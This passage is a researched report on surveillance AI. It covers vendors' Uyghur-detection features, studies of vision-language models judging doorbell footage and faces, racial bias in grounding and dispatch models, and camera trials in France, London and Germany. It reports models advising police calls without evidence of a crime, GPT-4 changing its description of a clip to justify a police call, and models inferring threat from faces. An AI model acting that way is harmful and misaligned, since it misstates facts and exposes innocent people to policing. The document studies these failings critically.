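Vendors say most of these systems look for conduct or a particular suspect, but some Chinese vendors built products that looked for an ethnic group. In 2019 IPVM, an American publication that tests and investigates surveillance equipment, found that Hikvision was marketing a camera in China as able to identify Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority whom the Chinese government has detained in large numbers. Hikvision removed the listing after IPVM asked about it. In 2020 IPVM found a Huawei document reporting that a "Uyghur alarm" had passed a joint test with the face-recognition company Megvii. Huawei said the function had been only a test. In February 2021, IPVM and the *Los Angeles Times* reported on documents from Dahua, another large camera maker, that described real-time warnings about Uyghurs.

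The documents show that vendors built, tested or advertised these functions, but they are weaker evidence of how often police used them or how well they worked. Fewer errors in a gun detector mean fewer innocent people in handcuffs, but a more accurate ethnicity alert does more harm, because each correct flag singles out someone who has done nothing wrong.

In all three products, the vendor wrote the definition as one item on a closed list, so investigators could find it in a brochure or a test report. A general vision-language model does not need a predefined item. A user of an open-vocabulary monitor could request in a sentence what Huawei and Megvii tested as a dedicated function, and the main obstacle would be the vendor's list of forbidden words. The request would appear only in a search log, if the vendor keeps one.

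## Do the models flag some people and places more than others?

Even when a vendor's list of forbidden words stops customers from typing a race, the model can still react to skin colour, clothing or the look of a street that the request never mentions. Jain, Calacci and Wilson tested for this on real doorbell footage in *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*. The models they tested date from early 2024 and are several generations old, but no later study appears to have repeated the test on real surveillance video.

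### 928 doorbell videos

The videos came from public posts that Calacci collected from Ring's Neighbors app. The researchers chose 928 clips from 2019, recorded around Los Angeles, San Francisco and New York, each under a minute long and showing one person. Paid annotators noted what the person did, whether it was day or night, and the person's apparent gender and skin tone. They saw a theft or a completed or attempted break-in in 365 clips (39%). In the rest, someone came to the door and waited, left quickly, or talked to the resident.

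The researchers gave up to ten frames from each clip to GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet. They asked each model "Is there a crime happening?" and, separately, "Should the police be called?", and repeated each question three times. Both prompts described the person as "unfamiliar". The frames can't show whether that is true, and the word may have made the models more suspicious.

The models rarely reported a crime. Gemini never did, GPT-4 did in 10 of 2,784 responses, and Claude did in 12%. Yet Gemini and Claude recommended calling the police in about 45% of their responses. GPT-4 refused to answer four times out of five, and recommended calling the police in 20% of the answers it gave. The table compares the recommendations with what the annotators saw, leaving out GPT-4's refusals, and gives precision in the last column.

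| Model | Police advised, crime shown | Police advised, no crime shown | Share of flags that showed a crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 38.9% | 11.9% | 60% |
| Gemini 1.0 | 57.9% | 38.5% | 49% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46.6% | 43.0% | 41% |

Claude's flags were barely better than random ones, which would have been right 39% of the time. Gemini did better overall, though it recommended calling the police for 65% of the clips in which someone came to the door and left without committing an offence, but only 52% of the thefts.

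These shares are higher than they would be in everyday use, because people post clips that worry them, while doorbell cameras mostly record deliveries and neighbours. If one clip in a hundred showed a crime, about 3% of GPT-4's flags and 1.5% of Gemini's would be right.

### Different answers to similar questions

Jain and colleagues call the models' behaviour norm inconsistency, which means that a model applies different standards to similar situations or contradicts its own account of the facts. The answers "no crime" and "call the police" don't prove this on their own, because a sensible neighbour might call the police about someone trying door handles without being sure that a crime was under way.

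One pair of GPT-4's answers is harder to defend because the model's description of the facts changed with the question, as did its advice. A survey, *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), reprints the pair as an example of the problem. Asked the crime question, GPT-4 described a person standing near a door, "checking or reading some papers". Asked the police question about the same clip, it described the papers as "what looks like someone else's mail" and recommended calling the police about a possible theft. The annotators saw a visitor waiting for someone to come to the door.

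The models also disagreed with one another. GPT-4 and Gemini gave different kinds of response (yes, no or ambiguous) to 30% of the videos, Gemini and Claude to 65%, and GPT-4 and Claude to 77%. Replacing Gemini with Claude would have changed what a vendor's product treated as a police matter in most videos, even if the customer's request stayed the same.

### Neighbourhood and skin tone

Models had similar false alarm rates in white and minority neighbourhoods. The table gives the share of clips for which each model advised calling the police, split by whether the surrounding census tract was majority white.

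| Model | No crime, majority-white | No crime, majority-minority | Crime, majority-white | Crime, majority-minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 11.0% | 13.6% | 35.3% | 42.4% |
| Gemini 1.0 | 38.1% | 39.2% | 64.7% | 51.8% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 42.0% | 45.1% | 47.9% | 45.4% |

None of the differences between the two "no crime" columns is statistically significant. The clearest gap is for real crimes, where Gemini was 13 points more likely to recommend calling the police when the victim lived in a majority-white area. In minority areas, Claude flagged clips with and without a crime at almost the same rate, so its flags were little help in identifying crimes.

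The researchers also ran a regression, which estimates the effect of each feature of a clip while holding the others constant. In simplified form:

$$P(\text{yes}) = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{activity}} + \beta_{\text{night}} + \beta_{\text{person}} + \beta_w w + \dots$$

Here $w$ is the share of white residents in the area, and the remaining terms cover its median age, income, house prices and home ownership. The estimate of $\beta_w$ was −0.31 for GPT-4, −0.16 for Gemini and −0.09 for Claude, and only Claude's could easily be due to chance. If two clips were otherwise alike in everything the regression measures, GPT-4 would be about 19 percentage points less likely to recommend calling the police in an area that is 80% white than in one that is 20% white, and Gemini about 9 points less likely.

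The regression and the raw rates can both be right. Gemini also recommended calling the police more often in areas with many owner-occupied homes. If whiter areas have more such homes, the two effects would partly cancel in the raw rates.

The regression is still weak evidence of racial bias. GPT-4's refusals left only 257 videos to estimate fourteen coefficients from. The features in the regression explained 37% of the variation in GPT-4's decisions, 25% in Gemini's and 10% in Claude's. Much of the rest may come from things the annotators didn't record, such as clothing or visible objects, which could differ between neighbourhoods. Users also chose which clips to post, and Calacci's earlier study of Neighbors found that a neighbourhood's racial make-up affected how often its residents posted. The prompts didn't mention the location, so any effect of place had to come from the images, and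 the researchers couldn't tell which details produced it.

GPT-4's refusals could also bias the result. It refused slightly more often in areas with fewer white residents, though the evidence for that is weak. More recently, *VISTA* (Liao, Deng and Ren, 2026) showed that refusals can depend on who is in the picture. It put the same questions about pictures of different demographic groups to six models, and refusal rates ranged from 0 to 65% across groups. Phi-3.5-Vision, a small Microsoft model, refused 65% of the questions about pictures of Asian people, which the other models answered normally. Leaving refusals out of a bias test can therefore exclude more questions about one group than another.

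Dark skin did not raise the number of flags from any of the three models Jain and colleagues tested. Gemini was 6 points less likely to recommend the police for dark-skinned people and 9 points more likely to give an ambiguous answer. Jain and colleagues suspect that developers concentrated on skin-tone bias because researchers had criticised it in computer vision, and did not address less obvious cues such as neighbourhood.

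Night had a much larger effect, adding 33 to 48 points across the three models. This affects carers, delivery drivers and anyone else whose work takes them to other people's doors after dark. Gemini's explanation for flagging one real break-in began with a hoodie and sunglasses at night and described the person as "clearly up to no good", which is almost the same as what a British camera operator had said about four boys in a toy shop.

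### Three measures of a fair flag

Gemini's results look fair if fairness means that harmless visitors face the same risk of being flagged everywhere, but unfair if it means that victims get the same help. People who argue about biased flagging often use different measures of fairness without noticing. When real incidents are more common in one group than another, these measures can conflict even if the software works identically on both groups.

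Suppose 10,000 people pass through each of two stations, North and South. North has 100 real incidents and South has 20. Both use the same software, which catches 80% of incidents and has a false alarm rate of 1%.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Real incidents | 100 | 20 |
| Real incidents flagged | 80 | 16 |
| Harmless people flagged | 99 | 100 |
| Flag rate (share of everyone flagged) | 1.8% | 1.2% |
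| False alarm rate | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Precision (share of flags that are right) | 45% | 14% |

The false alarm rates are equal, but people in North are more likely to be flagged, and a flag in South is much more likely to be wrong. An engineer who wanted equal flag rates would have to flag 63 more people in South. The software missed four incidents there, so at least 59 of the 63 new flags would be false alarms.

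Equal precision comes at a different price. With $p$ as the share of people involved in real incidents, the definitions of the measures imply:

$$\text{false alarm rate} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}} \times \text{detection rate}$$

If precision and the detection rate are the same in both stations but $p$ differs, the false alarm rates must also differ, unless the software makes no false alarms. To bring South up to 45% precision while still catching 16 incidents, the engineer would have to cut its false alarms from 100 to about 20. A harmless person in North would then be five times as likely to be flagged as a harmless person in South.

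Equal false alarm rates are usually the best place to start, because they protect people who have done nothing wrong and fit the definition of disparate flagging. They need to be paired with equal detection rates, because false alarm rates alone would not show that Gemini misses victims in minority areas.

False alarm rates depend on someone's decision about who was harmless. Suppose a shop manager defines loitering as standing outside for ten minutes, and 200 of 1,000 passing teenagers do this, compared with 20 of 1,000 passing adults. Software that applies the definition perfectly flags 20% of the teenagers and 2% of the adults, with no false alarms in either group. Only the flag rates show the difference, and any fault lies in the manager's definition. Flag rates are therefore worth publishing, even though equal flag rates are a poor target.

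### Judging threat from a face

Most tests of newer models have been simpler than tests on doorbell footage. *VESSI* (Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2026) ran four small vision-language models on the crime videos of UCF-Crime and gave each a score that combined detection, speed and a penalty for flagging too much. The score doesn't account for differences between groups of people. Tests that do compare groups tend to use still pictures.

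*FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) tested eight models on 1,505 photographs of real adult faces. Nine of its multiple-choice questions concerned law enforcement, such as whether the person poses a security threat or looks suspicious in a public place. These questions can't be answered from a face, so the right answer was nearly always "Cannot tell". On these questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was right 86% of the time and Meta's Llama 3.2 7%, with an average of 60% across the eight models. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL scored 83%, but its successor, Qwen3-VL, scored 46%. A vendor who made that upgrade could have ended up with a product much more likely to judge strangers by their faces.

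A person's face doesn't justify a flag, so almost every flag in this test is a false alarm. Flag rates differed little between groups. On the law-enforcement questions, the gaps averaged 1.8 percentage points by gender, 2.1 by race and 1.2 by age.

A model can treat groups almost equally and still have a serious fault. Llama 3.2 assigned an unsupported role or status in 99% of the cases where it should have declined, and the groups differed by less than one percentage point. When flags are rare, a small gap can also be a large ratio. Another model, InternVL3, gave an unfavourable answer to healthcare questions 0.1% of the time for Asian faces and 0.9% of the time for Black faces, a ninefold difference. But with 171 Asian faces and six questions, 0.1% is about one answer, and a second would have halved the ratio. Khazaie and colleagues report no confidence intervals.

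The wording of a question also affects how much bias a test finds. In *Ask Me Again Differently*, Malik, Abdullah and colleagues (2025) asked five small open models whether 5,010 faces had each of 100 personality traits, phrasing every question five ways. The models gave "yes" an above-average probability for Middle Eastern faces on at least 88% of the negative traits. Rewording a question often changed the answers significantly.

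The overall bias score is less useful because it doesn't show whether the differences between groups are large enough to matter. It counts a trait as biased if any of the five phrasings shows a statistically significant difference. With a 5% chance of a fluke each time, a perfectly fair model could score as high as 23 out of 100. All five models scored 98 or more, so they clearly treat groups differently.

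### Asking for "the suspicious person"

An open-vocabulary monitor often has to pick out which person in a picture matches a phrase. In *When Pointing Becomes Profiling*, Azizi, Razmara and colleagues (2026) tested SteerViT, a model that takes a phrase and produces a heatmap showing which part of an image fits it best. They arranged four people in a grid, identical except for apparent race, and entered phrases that the picture gave no basis for matching to one person over another.

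Crime words such as "the thief" made the heatmap peak on the Black person 9.2 percentage points more often than occupation names did. The phrase "the suspicious person" picked out the Black person 33 points more often than "the person" did. On 1,026 real photographs, the effect of crime words was smaller, at 2.6 points, but still very unlikely to be due to chance.

Part of the problem is that SteerViT always highlights some part of an image, whatever the request, because it divides a fixed total of attention among the parts. Azizi and colleagues tried to use its heatmap to separate requests the model should answer, such as "the police officer", from ones it should refuse, such as "the criminal", but the results were no better than chance. A search tool built on such a model would return somebody for "the suspicious person" even in a room where nobody was behaving suspiciously.

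A plain description can also pick out the wrong person. Among four women of different races, the description "the man" selected the Black woman 76% of the time, compared with 38% for "the person". A guard searching for a man in a blue shirt could end up following a Black woman in a blue shirt.

SteerViT is close to a worst case. All seven released versions showed the crime-word effect, which ranged from 2.4 to 9.2 points, and the researchers focused on the most biased one. Crime words had no such effect on four other models that find objects from text, including Qwen2.5-VL. So this kind of profiling is avoidable, and a buyer can't tell whether one model does it from tests of another.

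An older result concerns systems that caption images before scoring them. Fraser and Kiritchenko (2024) used sets of AI-generated images that show the same scene but vary the person's race and gender. According to Jain and colleagues, captions of Black men in crime-related scenes were more likely to mention violence and to include weapons that weren't in the image.

### A possible source in the training data

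The captions that models learn from associate some groups with crime more than others. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to label the people in a public collection of some 400 million captioned web images, which developers have used to train open versions of CLIP. They then compared the people in images whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words with the people in the whole collection.

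| Group, as labelled by software | Change in share among images with crime words |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Latino | +19% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

A caption describes a whole picture, so a person in a picture captioned with the word "murder" may be a victim, a witness or a detective. A model trained to match pictures with captions can't reliably learn which. The race labels are also uncertain, because even two human annotators agreed only moderately about the race of the people they were shown.

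How often a word appeared with men or women in the collection predicted 60% to 70% of the variation in gender bias across words in CLIP and in Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The results for race were inconclusive because too few captions paired the words studied with non-white people. It is plausible but unproven that racial bias in flagging comes from web captions.

SteerViT shows that removing crime words from the training captions would not be enough to prevent the effect. "Criminal" and "thief" never appeared in the captions used to train it to follow text, and the language model that reads its prompts placed crime words no closer to "Black" than it placed the names of occupations. Azizi and colleagues traced most of the effect to the last two of the six layers that feed text into the image model. Switching off one of those layers cut the crime-word effect from 9.2 points to 0.5.

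### Bias in ambiguous cases

Monitors that describe a scene in words also depend on how a language model responds to the description. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 recent language models 15 written emergency calls and asked them to rate each call's priority from 1 (no officer needed) to 5 (most urgent). Each call had two versions, one with a detail about a person's religious dress, gender or race changed or left out.

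For calls about violence in progress, such as a stabbing, the detail made almost no difference, with an average shift of 0.015 levels. The average shift was 0.207 levels for ambiguous calls, such as one about a man standing near a monument for half an hour, which a manager might call loitering. All 34 shifts of half a level or more came from ambiguous calls.

Some shifts matched stereotypes and others went against them. When the person who left a bag in the subway wore Islamic dress or had a Muslim name, the average priority in English rose by 0.39 levels. The same kind of detail lowered the priority of the man near the monument by 0.23 levels, mostly because of a few models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, which lowered it by 1.67. When a caller was followed home at night and described the follower as a Black man, the priority fell by 0.22 levels compared with a call that gave no description.

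Training meant to suppress racial stereotypes may have gone too far in these cases, though the experiment can't confirm that. The caller may wait longer for help because they accurately described the man behind them. An auditor who checked only for extra suspicion would miss this harm.

These results also make the doorbell test's figures on skin tone less reassuring. The average effect can be close to zero even if skin tone raised suspicion in some clips and lowered it in others, and the lower suspicion in some clips doesn't help the people flagged in the rest.

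A model's judgement of a place may depend on the viewpoint the prompt sets. *Multimodal Large Language Models Predict Urban Safety Perception* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers showed models identical city scenes and told them to answer as members of different racial groups. Answering as a Black person made the models more likely to judge a scene unsafe, by 22 points for LLaVA and Qwen and 10 for GPT-5.1. Answering as a white person changed the results by only about −2 to +3 points, so the models' answers when the prompt names no viewpoint are close to those they give as a white person. These results show what the models attribute to Black residents, not what those residents think of the streets.

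### Clothing, age and disability

This research is mostly about race, but camera operators also watched people because they were young, scruffy or wearing hoods. To test such cues, Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues generated 500 faces for *StylisticBias* (2026), plus about 50 versions of each with a single feature changed. They then made six models choose between pairs of descriptions such as "honest" and "fraudulent".

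Judgements varied more by age and body type than by ethnicity or gender. The typical spread between groups was 0.075 for age, 0.069 for body type, 0.038 for ethnicity and 0.030 for gender, out of a maximum of 0.5. Models judged elderly and obese people less favourably. Among features a person can change, clothing style had the largest effect, and worn or distressed clothes shifted judgements more than smart ones did.

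Most of the change was in judgements of wealth and style. Judgements of honesty and trustworthiness changed less, so the result is only indirect evidence that shabby clothes lead to suspicion. The pictures that varied clothing also showed the whole body, whereas the originals showed only the head and shoulders, so the framing may explain part of the effect.

The closest these tests come to covering homelessness is worn clothes, so the most direct evidence is still the French trial, where homeless people set off abandoned-object alerts. A vision-language model would probably recognise a person on a bench as a person, but it might describe him as poor. Whether that leads to a flag depends on the customer's prompt and how the model interprets it.

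The available tests on disabled people measure how models describe them, not whether models find them suspicious. Panda, Yadav and Malviya (2026), in *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models*, asked 15 models to describe pictures of people, with and without mentioning a disability in the prompt. Mentioning a disability made the models speculate beyond what the picture showed and describe the person in terms of what they lacked.

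*VIGNETTE* (2025) tested three models and found a more basic error. The models were less accurate at identifying some disabled people and their activities than they were for people described as athletic or healthy. They also did poorly with Sikh people, even when a turban was visible. A monitoring system that misidentifies what someone is doing, for example by mistaking an unsteady walk for drunkenness, can flag them even if its definition of abnormal is reasonable. Neither test used surveillance footage, so the false alarm rate for disabled people remains unknown.

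## How did behaviour-detecting cameras perform in public trials?

Benchmark tests leave out much of what determines whether a guard approaches someone, including the camera's position, the chosen alert threshold, and whether anyone is free to respond. Public trials include these factors. France, London and two German cities have run such trials, using purpose-built detectors and closed lists of events instead of vision-language models. Detection should be easier with a closed list because the events are specified in advance.

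### Four French operators

France's trial covered only large sporting, cultural and recreational events, and could legally run until the end of March 2025. The eight situations the system was permitted to flag were a person or vehicle in a forbidden zone, movement in the wrong direction, excessive crowd density, crowd movement, abandoned objects, weapons, fires, and a person on the ground after a fall.

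The four operators were SNCF, RATP, the Paris police and the town of Cannes. The interior ministry chose the suppliers through a single national tender. The first three operators used software from Wintics, and Cannes used a rival product from Videtics. By the end of 2024 the operators had run the software at about 30 events, in some 70 places and on about 800 cameras, according to the Comité d'évaluation. The results therefore come mostly from one company's detectors in and around Paris.

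Each operator kept its own statistics. The Paris police collected none during the Olympics because officers had barely begun to use the software, so their figures come from the Paralympics. RATP's figures come from the Olympics, and SNCF's cover 56 days spread over six events.

| Event | Operator | Alerts | Wrong alerts | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion into a forbidden zone | RATP | 1,546 | 324 | 21% |
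| Intrusion into a forbidden zone | SNCF | 893 | 233 | 26% |
| Crowd density | Paris police | 401 | 42 | 10% |
| Crowd density | RATP | 346 | 41 | 12% |
| Wrong direction | Paris police | 21 | 0 | 0% |
| Crowd movement | Paris police | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Fire | Paris police | 7 | 3 | 43% |
| Abandoned object | RATP | 193 | 151 | 78% |
| Abandoned object | SNCF | 629 | 423 | 67% |

SNCF's claim that more than 80% of its 989 alerts during the Olympics were correct doesn't fit its other figures. Since most of its abandoned-object alerts were wrong, that rate would require at least 685 correct intrusion alerts during the Olympics alone. SNCF counted only 660 across the six events, which appear to include the Olympics.

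The table also can't show what the software missed. Counting misses requires someone to watch the same video without the software's help. The operators rarely did this, so for most events the trial measured how often alerts were wrong but not how often incidents went unnoticed. At the Olympic rowing venue in Vaires-sur-Marne, the software flagged two police patrols that had entered a closed area. The police checked whether it had missed any others only after the committee asked, and found that it hadn't. The committee would have liked staff to leave bags unattended, walk into forbidden zones and simulate fires to see how many the software caught.

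### Which events the software could recognise

The software did best when an event depended only on where people were. The Comité d'évaluation called performance broadly satisfactory for intrusion, direction of travel and crowd density. At one Olympic site, a single step the wrong way was enough to trigger an alert. SNCF's intrusion alerts caught people crossing the tracks and people who had gone into a closed area to urinate.

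Even these alerts sometimes failed. A camera flattens the scene, so the head and chest of someone standing safely on a platform can appear to be over the track. Passengers stepping off a train set off intrusion alerts because the software could not detect the train's edges. At Vaires-sur-Marne, the software also flagged swaying branches, animals and insects. Density counts were less accurate when cameras were mounted too high to distinguish people in a tight crowd, or so low that people blocked one another from view.

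The good density results are also partly due to the high thresholds operators chose, because a detector that raises few alerts has few chances to raise a false one. All five of SNCF's density alerts during the Olympics were correct, but five are too few to establish much.

Crowd movement was harder to assess. RATP received one crowd-movement alert in the whole trial, at a Taylor Swift concert. SNCF received two, and reported that the software could mistake people calmly walking in the same direction for a rush. The committee lists crowd movement among the satisfactory events in one passage but calls the results uncertain in the next, and "uncertain" is the better description given so few alerts.

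Only Cannes tested gun detection, because Wintics had decided its own software was not good enough. At the film festival in May 2024, the Videtics software raised alerts for people stretching out an arm or scratching their noses, and missed some guns that police officers wore close to the body. By the Christmas market, with lower cameras and better settings, it recognised soldiers' rifles, but it also flagged toy pistols and still confused bag straps and pushchairs with guns.

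The results for fires and falls were very poor. Both companies' software mistook car headlights, flashing emergency lights, illuminated signs and sunlight on fountains for fires. The fall detector in Cannes once classified the pavement as a person on the ground. The Paris police tried fall detection while setting up the system, found that it confused people with any object of similar size, and never used it live.

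### When is a bag abandoned?

The decree permits software to detect "abandoned objects" but does not define the term. The software needs settings for how long an object must stand alone, how close a person must be to count as its owner, and which part of the picture to analyse.

The Comité d'évaluation gives the example of software that raises an alert when nobody has stood beside a suitcase for one minute. The owner may be a metre away, just outside the picture. An operator could call that alert a mistake, but the committee notes that one could equally say the software worked, because someone should check. Two railways could therefore report different error rates for the same alerts on the same video.

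The software can also miss an abandoned bag, which is harder to notice than a false alarm. It may not identify people, so it can't tell a bag's owner from a stranger, and it may treat a forgotten suitcase as attended if anyone stands beside it. It detected bags most reliably when the space around them was completely empty, which is unusual in a busy station. It could also overlook an owner who was sitting down, whose clothes matched the floor or wall, or whose legs were hidden behind the luggage.

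SNCF then had to decide which objects mattered. It chose to check anything with opaque contents, such as a suitcase or a dark bin bag, and anything dangerous in itself, such as a gas cylinder. It considered buckets, brooms and posts irrelevant. The software did not include this rule, so staff applied it to each alert by hand. During the Olympics, 102 of SNCF's 270 abandoned-object alerts (38%) showed a real unattended object, but 81 of those were cleaning equipment. Excluding them left 21 useful alerts, or 8% of the total.

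The people who set up each camera also chose how soon the software could repeat an alert. RATP set this gap at 30 seconds to avoid missing anything important, so a cleaning trolley parked for ten minutes could produce up to 20 alerts. A longer gap would make the statistics look better without improving the detector.

Waiting longer before calling a bag abandoned would also reduce false alerts, but the owner would be more likely to have left the station by the time staff saw the bag. SNCF puts a security cordon around about 14,000 unattended objects a year, and has 20 minutes after discovering one to investigate it. The Paris police saw little use in detecting bags on the street and left that detector off, so the same two words in the decree led to a sensitive alarm on the metro and none outside it.

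Staff faced a similar choice when drawing the forbidden zone. They had to shrink it to stop the software from flagging people who only appeared to be on the track. But someone sitting on the platform edge with their legs over the side also appears on both the platform and the track, and is in real danger. The zone's boundary determines which of these people the software flags.

### Few alerts led to action

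| Operator and period | Alerts | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| RATP, Olympics | 2,085 | Staff passed 14 to the security control room |
| SNCF, six events | 1,552 | Staff intervened 7 times |
| Cannes, film festival | 37,194 | Nobody needed to go to the scene |
| Paris police, Paralympics | 431 | The police found 55 useful |

In Cannes, one officer per shift had to deal with an alert every 30 seconds, day and night, for 13 days. About 11,500 alerts went unprocessed. Across all its events, the town sent officers to check only one alert, about a weapon at the Christmas market that turned out to be a blunt sword won at a fairground stall.

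There was no agreed definition of an intervention. The Paris police said 55 alerts prompted some action from the command room, but the committee counted only one intervention by the force, for an intrusion at Vaires-sur-Marne. RATP claimed 62 operational interventions, but the committee describes these as cases sent to the control room for a further check, of which only a few led anyone to go and look.

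The operators had a reasonable explanation for the low numbers. The Olympics filled Paris with police, so guards and officers usually noticed trouble before the software did. At one stadium, the police pointed a camera at a side entrance that officers were already guarding. The software was more useful at Vaires-sur-Marne, where it covered a large, uninhabited stretch of riverbank without constant patrols. SNCF also avoided stations where no guard could arrive in time to act on an alert, such as one about a person on the tracks.

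Alerts also took some work to check. The software could show technicians what had triggered an alert during setup, but it could not do this in live use, so SNCF staff looked through neighbouring cameras for the cause and did not always find it easily.

The legal restrictions prevented some uses that the police wanted. During the Olympics, a stone marten damaged a fibre-optic cable near the Château de Vincennes on three nights in a row. The police considered using intrusion detection to find the cause, but the law did not clearly allow it and the paperwork would have taken too long. An officer identified the animal by looking through ordinary footage instead.

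### Did the French software discriminate?

The Comité d'évaluation found no discriminatory use, though it considered the risk real. It looked mainly at where operators had placed the software. An operator could discriminate by running it on only one stand of a stadium to target younger or poorer fans, or by choosing stations according to who uses them. RATP picked stations near venues and at major interchanges, and the committee accepted that passengers' backgrounds had played no part in the choice.

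France's rights ombudsman, the Défenseure des droits, also raised the possibility that software might classify a disabled person's equipment as a forbidden object, or that an operator might use it to find groups of people standing about in working-class neighbourhoods. She thought the short list of permitted events helped prevent this.

The committee's finding covers how operators used the software. It does not establish that the software made equal numbers of mistakes about different groups, and none of the operators' statistics compare groups. Of SNCF's 168 wrong abandoned-object alerts during the Olympics, at most 39 could have come from mistaking people, including homeless people and other seated passengers, for objects. The other alerts involved station furniture (94) or puddles, reflections or light (35). Thirty-nine is a small number, but one person who sits in the same station every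 day could account for several of those alerts.

The committee thought the error might expose homeless people to more targeting if someone used the software outside its legal purpose. But the error could draw attention to them even without misuse, because an operator who opens an alert about a suitcase and sees a man sitting against a wall is already watching him.

### Willesden Green

Transport for London (TfL) ran software on the existing cameras at Willesden Green, an Underground station in north-west London, from October 2022 to September 2023. *Smart Stations Willesden Green Station End of PoC Review*, published by TfL, describes how TfL staff began with 77 ideas for things to detect. In discussions with station employees, they cut these to 11 groups, including suicide prevention, mobility assistance, antisocial behaviour and fare evasion.

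The software produced more than 44,000 alerts and sent 19,000 of them, about 55 a day, to supervisors. The totals include alerts that TfL staff set off on purpose while testing, which matters most for the rare events.

| What the software looked for | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Fare evasion | over 26,000 |
| Someone at a platform-end gate or on a closed platform | over 7,000 |
| Someone with a pram | 4,276 |
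| Someone past the yellow line for over 30 seconds | 2,194 |
| Someone on a bench for over 10 minutes | 1,953 |
| An unfolded bike or an e-scooter | 644 |
| Loitering for over 10 minutes in an area chosen for safeguarding | 433 |
| An unattended item | 76 |
| Raised arms | 66 |
| A wheelchair | 59 |
| Loitering for over 15 minutes in the ticket hall | 20 |
| A weapon | 6 |

TfL's definition of loitering is much better than the single word a shop manager might type, because it names a place and a number of minutes, and TfL's safeguarding specialists helped set the limits. Some of the limits reflect how people had behaved before earlier suicide attempts on the network. The man asleep on the station bench, whom the French software might have mistaken for luggage, would have triggered an alert here after ten minutes, and that alert might have brought him help. Anyone who sat there as long waiting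 for a friend would also have triggered one. The system raised about five bench alerts a day, and most were presumably harmless.

Supervisors acknowledged only 36% of safeguarding alerts, such as those about passengers in distress, compared with 63% of alerts about crime and antisocial behaviour. TfL noticed staff making many more announcements asking people to step back from the yellow line, but its review does not establish whether these prevented any injuries.

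TfL wanted to detect aggression but could not get enough training data, so it had the software detect raised arms instead, which it considered common in aggressive behaviour. Threatened employees could also raise their arms to summon help, but people raise their arms to wave, stretch or point at a departure board too. The software produced 66 raised-arm alerts, and staff reported no workplace violence during the trial.

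The bike detector performed worse. Staff had not asked for it, but the project team wanted to see whether it would work. The software couldn't tell an unfolded bike from other bikes, or an e-scooter from a child's scooter, and TfL eventually switched both detectors off. They had produced 644 of the 720 alerts in the crime and antisocial behaviour group, so the total greatly overstated disorder at the station.

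Fare-evasion alerts rose sharply when children were travelling to and from school. When parents and children passed through the gates together, the software correctly detected two people entering on one opening but wrongly treated this as an offence. TfL fixed this by setting the software to ignore anyone shorter than the gate. The software also flagged train drivers, who had to use a platform-end gate whenever a train terminated there, so TfL stopped monitoring one of the gates.

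The detector for people on the floor was one of a group of alerts for injured and unwell passengers. It found people who had fallen, but it also repeatedly flagged rough sleepers and beggars at the station's two entrances. TfL presents flagging them as a chance to offer care and assistance. The review doesn't record what staff did after these alerts, so it is impossible to know how many people were helped and how many were moved on.

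TfL had promised to blur every face, but six months into the trial it approved showing the faces of people the software flagged for fare evasion, to identify repeat offenders. It also planned to keep their images for longer than the usual 14 days. Staff filed too few reports for TfL to build a case against anyone.

The documents became widely known in February 2024, when WIRED reported on them. Techdirt's *Transport For London Adds AI To Its Cameras To Bust Fare Jumpers* pointed out that the trial combined weapon detection with monitoring of ordinary commuters. Big Brother Watch's *London Underground uses AI to monitor commuters’ behaviour in a new trail* (2024) called for more transparency and public consultation. The bench alerts are a good reason for consultation, since few passengers would guess that sitting down for ten minutes could trigger an alert on a supervisor's screen.

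### Mannheim and Hamburg

The German systems look for violence, not for people waiting or lying down. In Mannheim, where the project began in 2018, the software reduces each person to a "digital skeleton" of body and limb positions, then classifies what the skeleton is doing. It runs on separate computers alongside ordinary video monitoring, according to *Intelligent video surveillance enhances safety and privacy*, a page by Fraunhofer IOSB, the research institute that develops the software.

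After more than five years, the state government of Baden-Württemberg still had no accuracy figures. In an answer published by the Landtag, the state parliament, it explained that developers were using the alarms only to improve the software and that nobody logged them in a standard way. Officers still had to find incidents themselves. The government nevertheless called the results very reliable and robust. *Vorstellung des Projekts KI-Videoschutz beim Polizeipräsidium Mannheim* (2023), an account by the detectives' union BDK of a visit that same month, describes a system that automatically alerts the police to suspicious activity, but does not mention that the police were not yet relying on the alerts.

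The state later extended the project to the end of 2026 to get the software ready for sale, according to another document from the Landtag of Baden-Württemberg. Aussiedlerbote's *Evaluation of video surveillance in Mannheim not until 2027* reports that a proper evaluation is due in early 2027.

In July 2023, Hamburg police began testing behaviour-detecting software with four cameras on Hansaplatz, a square near the main station (Euro Security, *Police work of the future*, 2023). The city reported that the software identified eleven incidents relevant to the police in three months, including a dangerous assault. The interior ministry told reporters that the system's added value was now "a given", according to Aussiedlerbote's *Police want to expand intelligent video surveillance*.

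Eleven incidents can't establish that without a count of false alarms and of the incidents that officers would have noticed anyway. If each of the four cameras raised one false alarm a month over the three months, about half of all alerts would be correct. If each raised one a day, or about 370 in total, only 3% would be. Berlinboxx reported that a representative of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, told Berlin politicians that the Hamburg and Mannheim systems had trouble telling an attack from a hug. The representative gave no counts either. The confusion is plausible because a skeleton shows two people with their arms around each other but not their expressions.

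Descriptions of the Hamburg system also differ on what it looks for. The ministry mentioned kicks, punches and shoves. A comparison by French officials, published by the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net (2025), describes behaviour "considered typical of a criminal act in preparation". Anyone can check a recording for a punch, but deciding that someone is preparing a crime means guessing what they intend. Hamburg has since used the software at Hansaplatz and on nearby Hachmannplatz, where it helped police respond to an assault, according to an automatically written summary in the OECD's *AI Surveillance Cameras Detect Violent Incidents in Hamburg* (2025).

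### Why did the staff like it?

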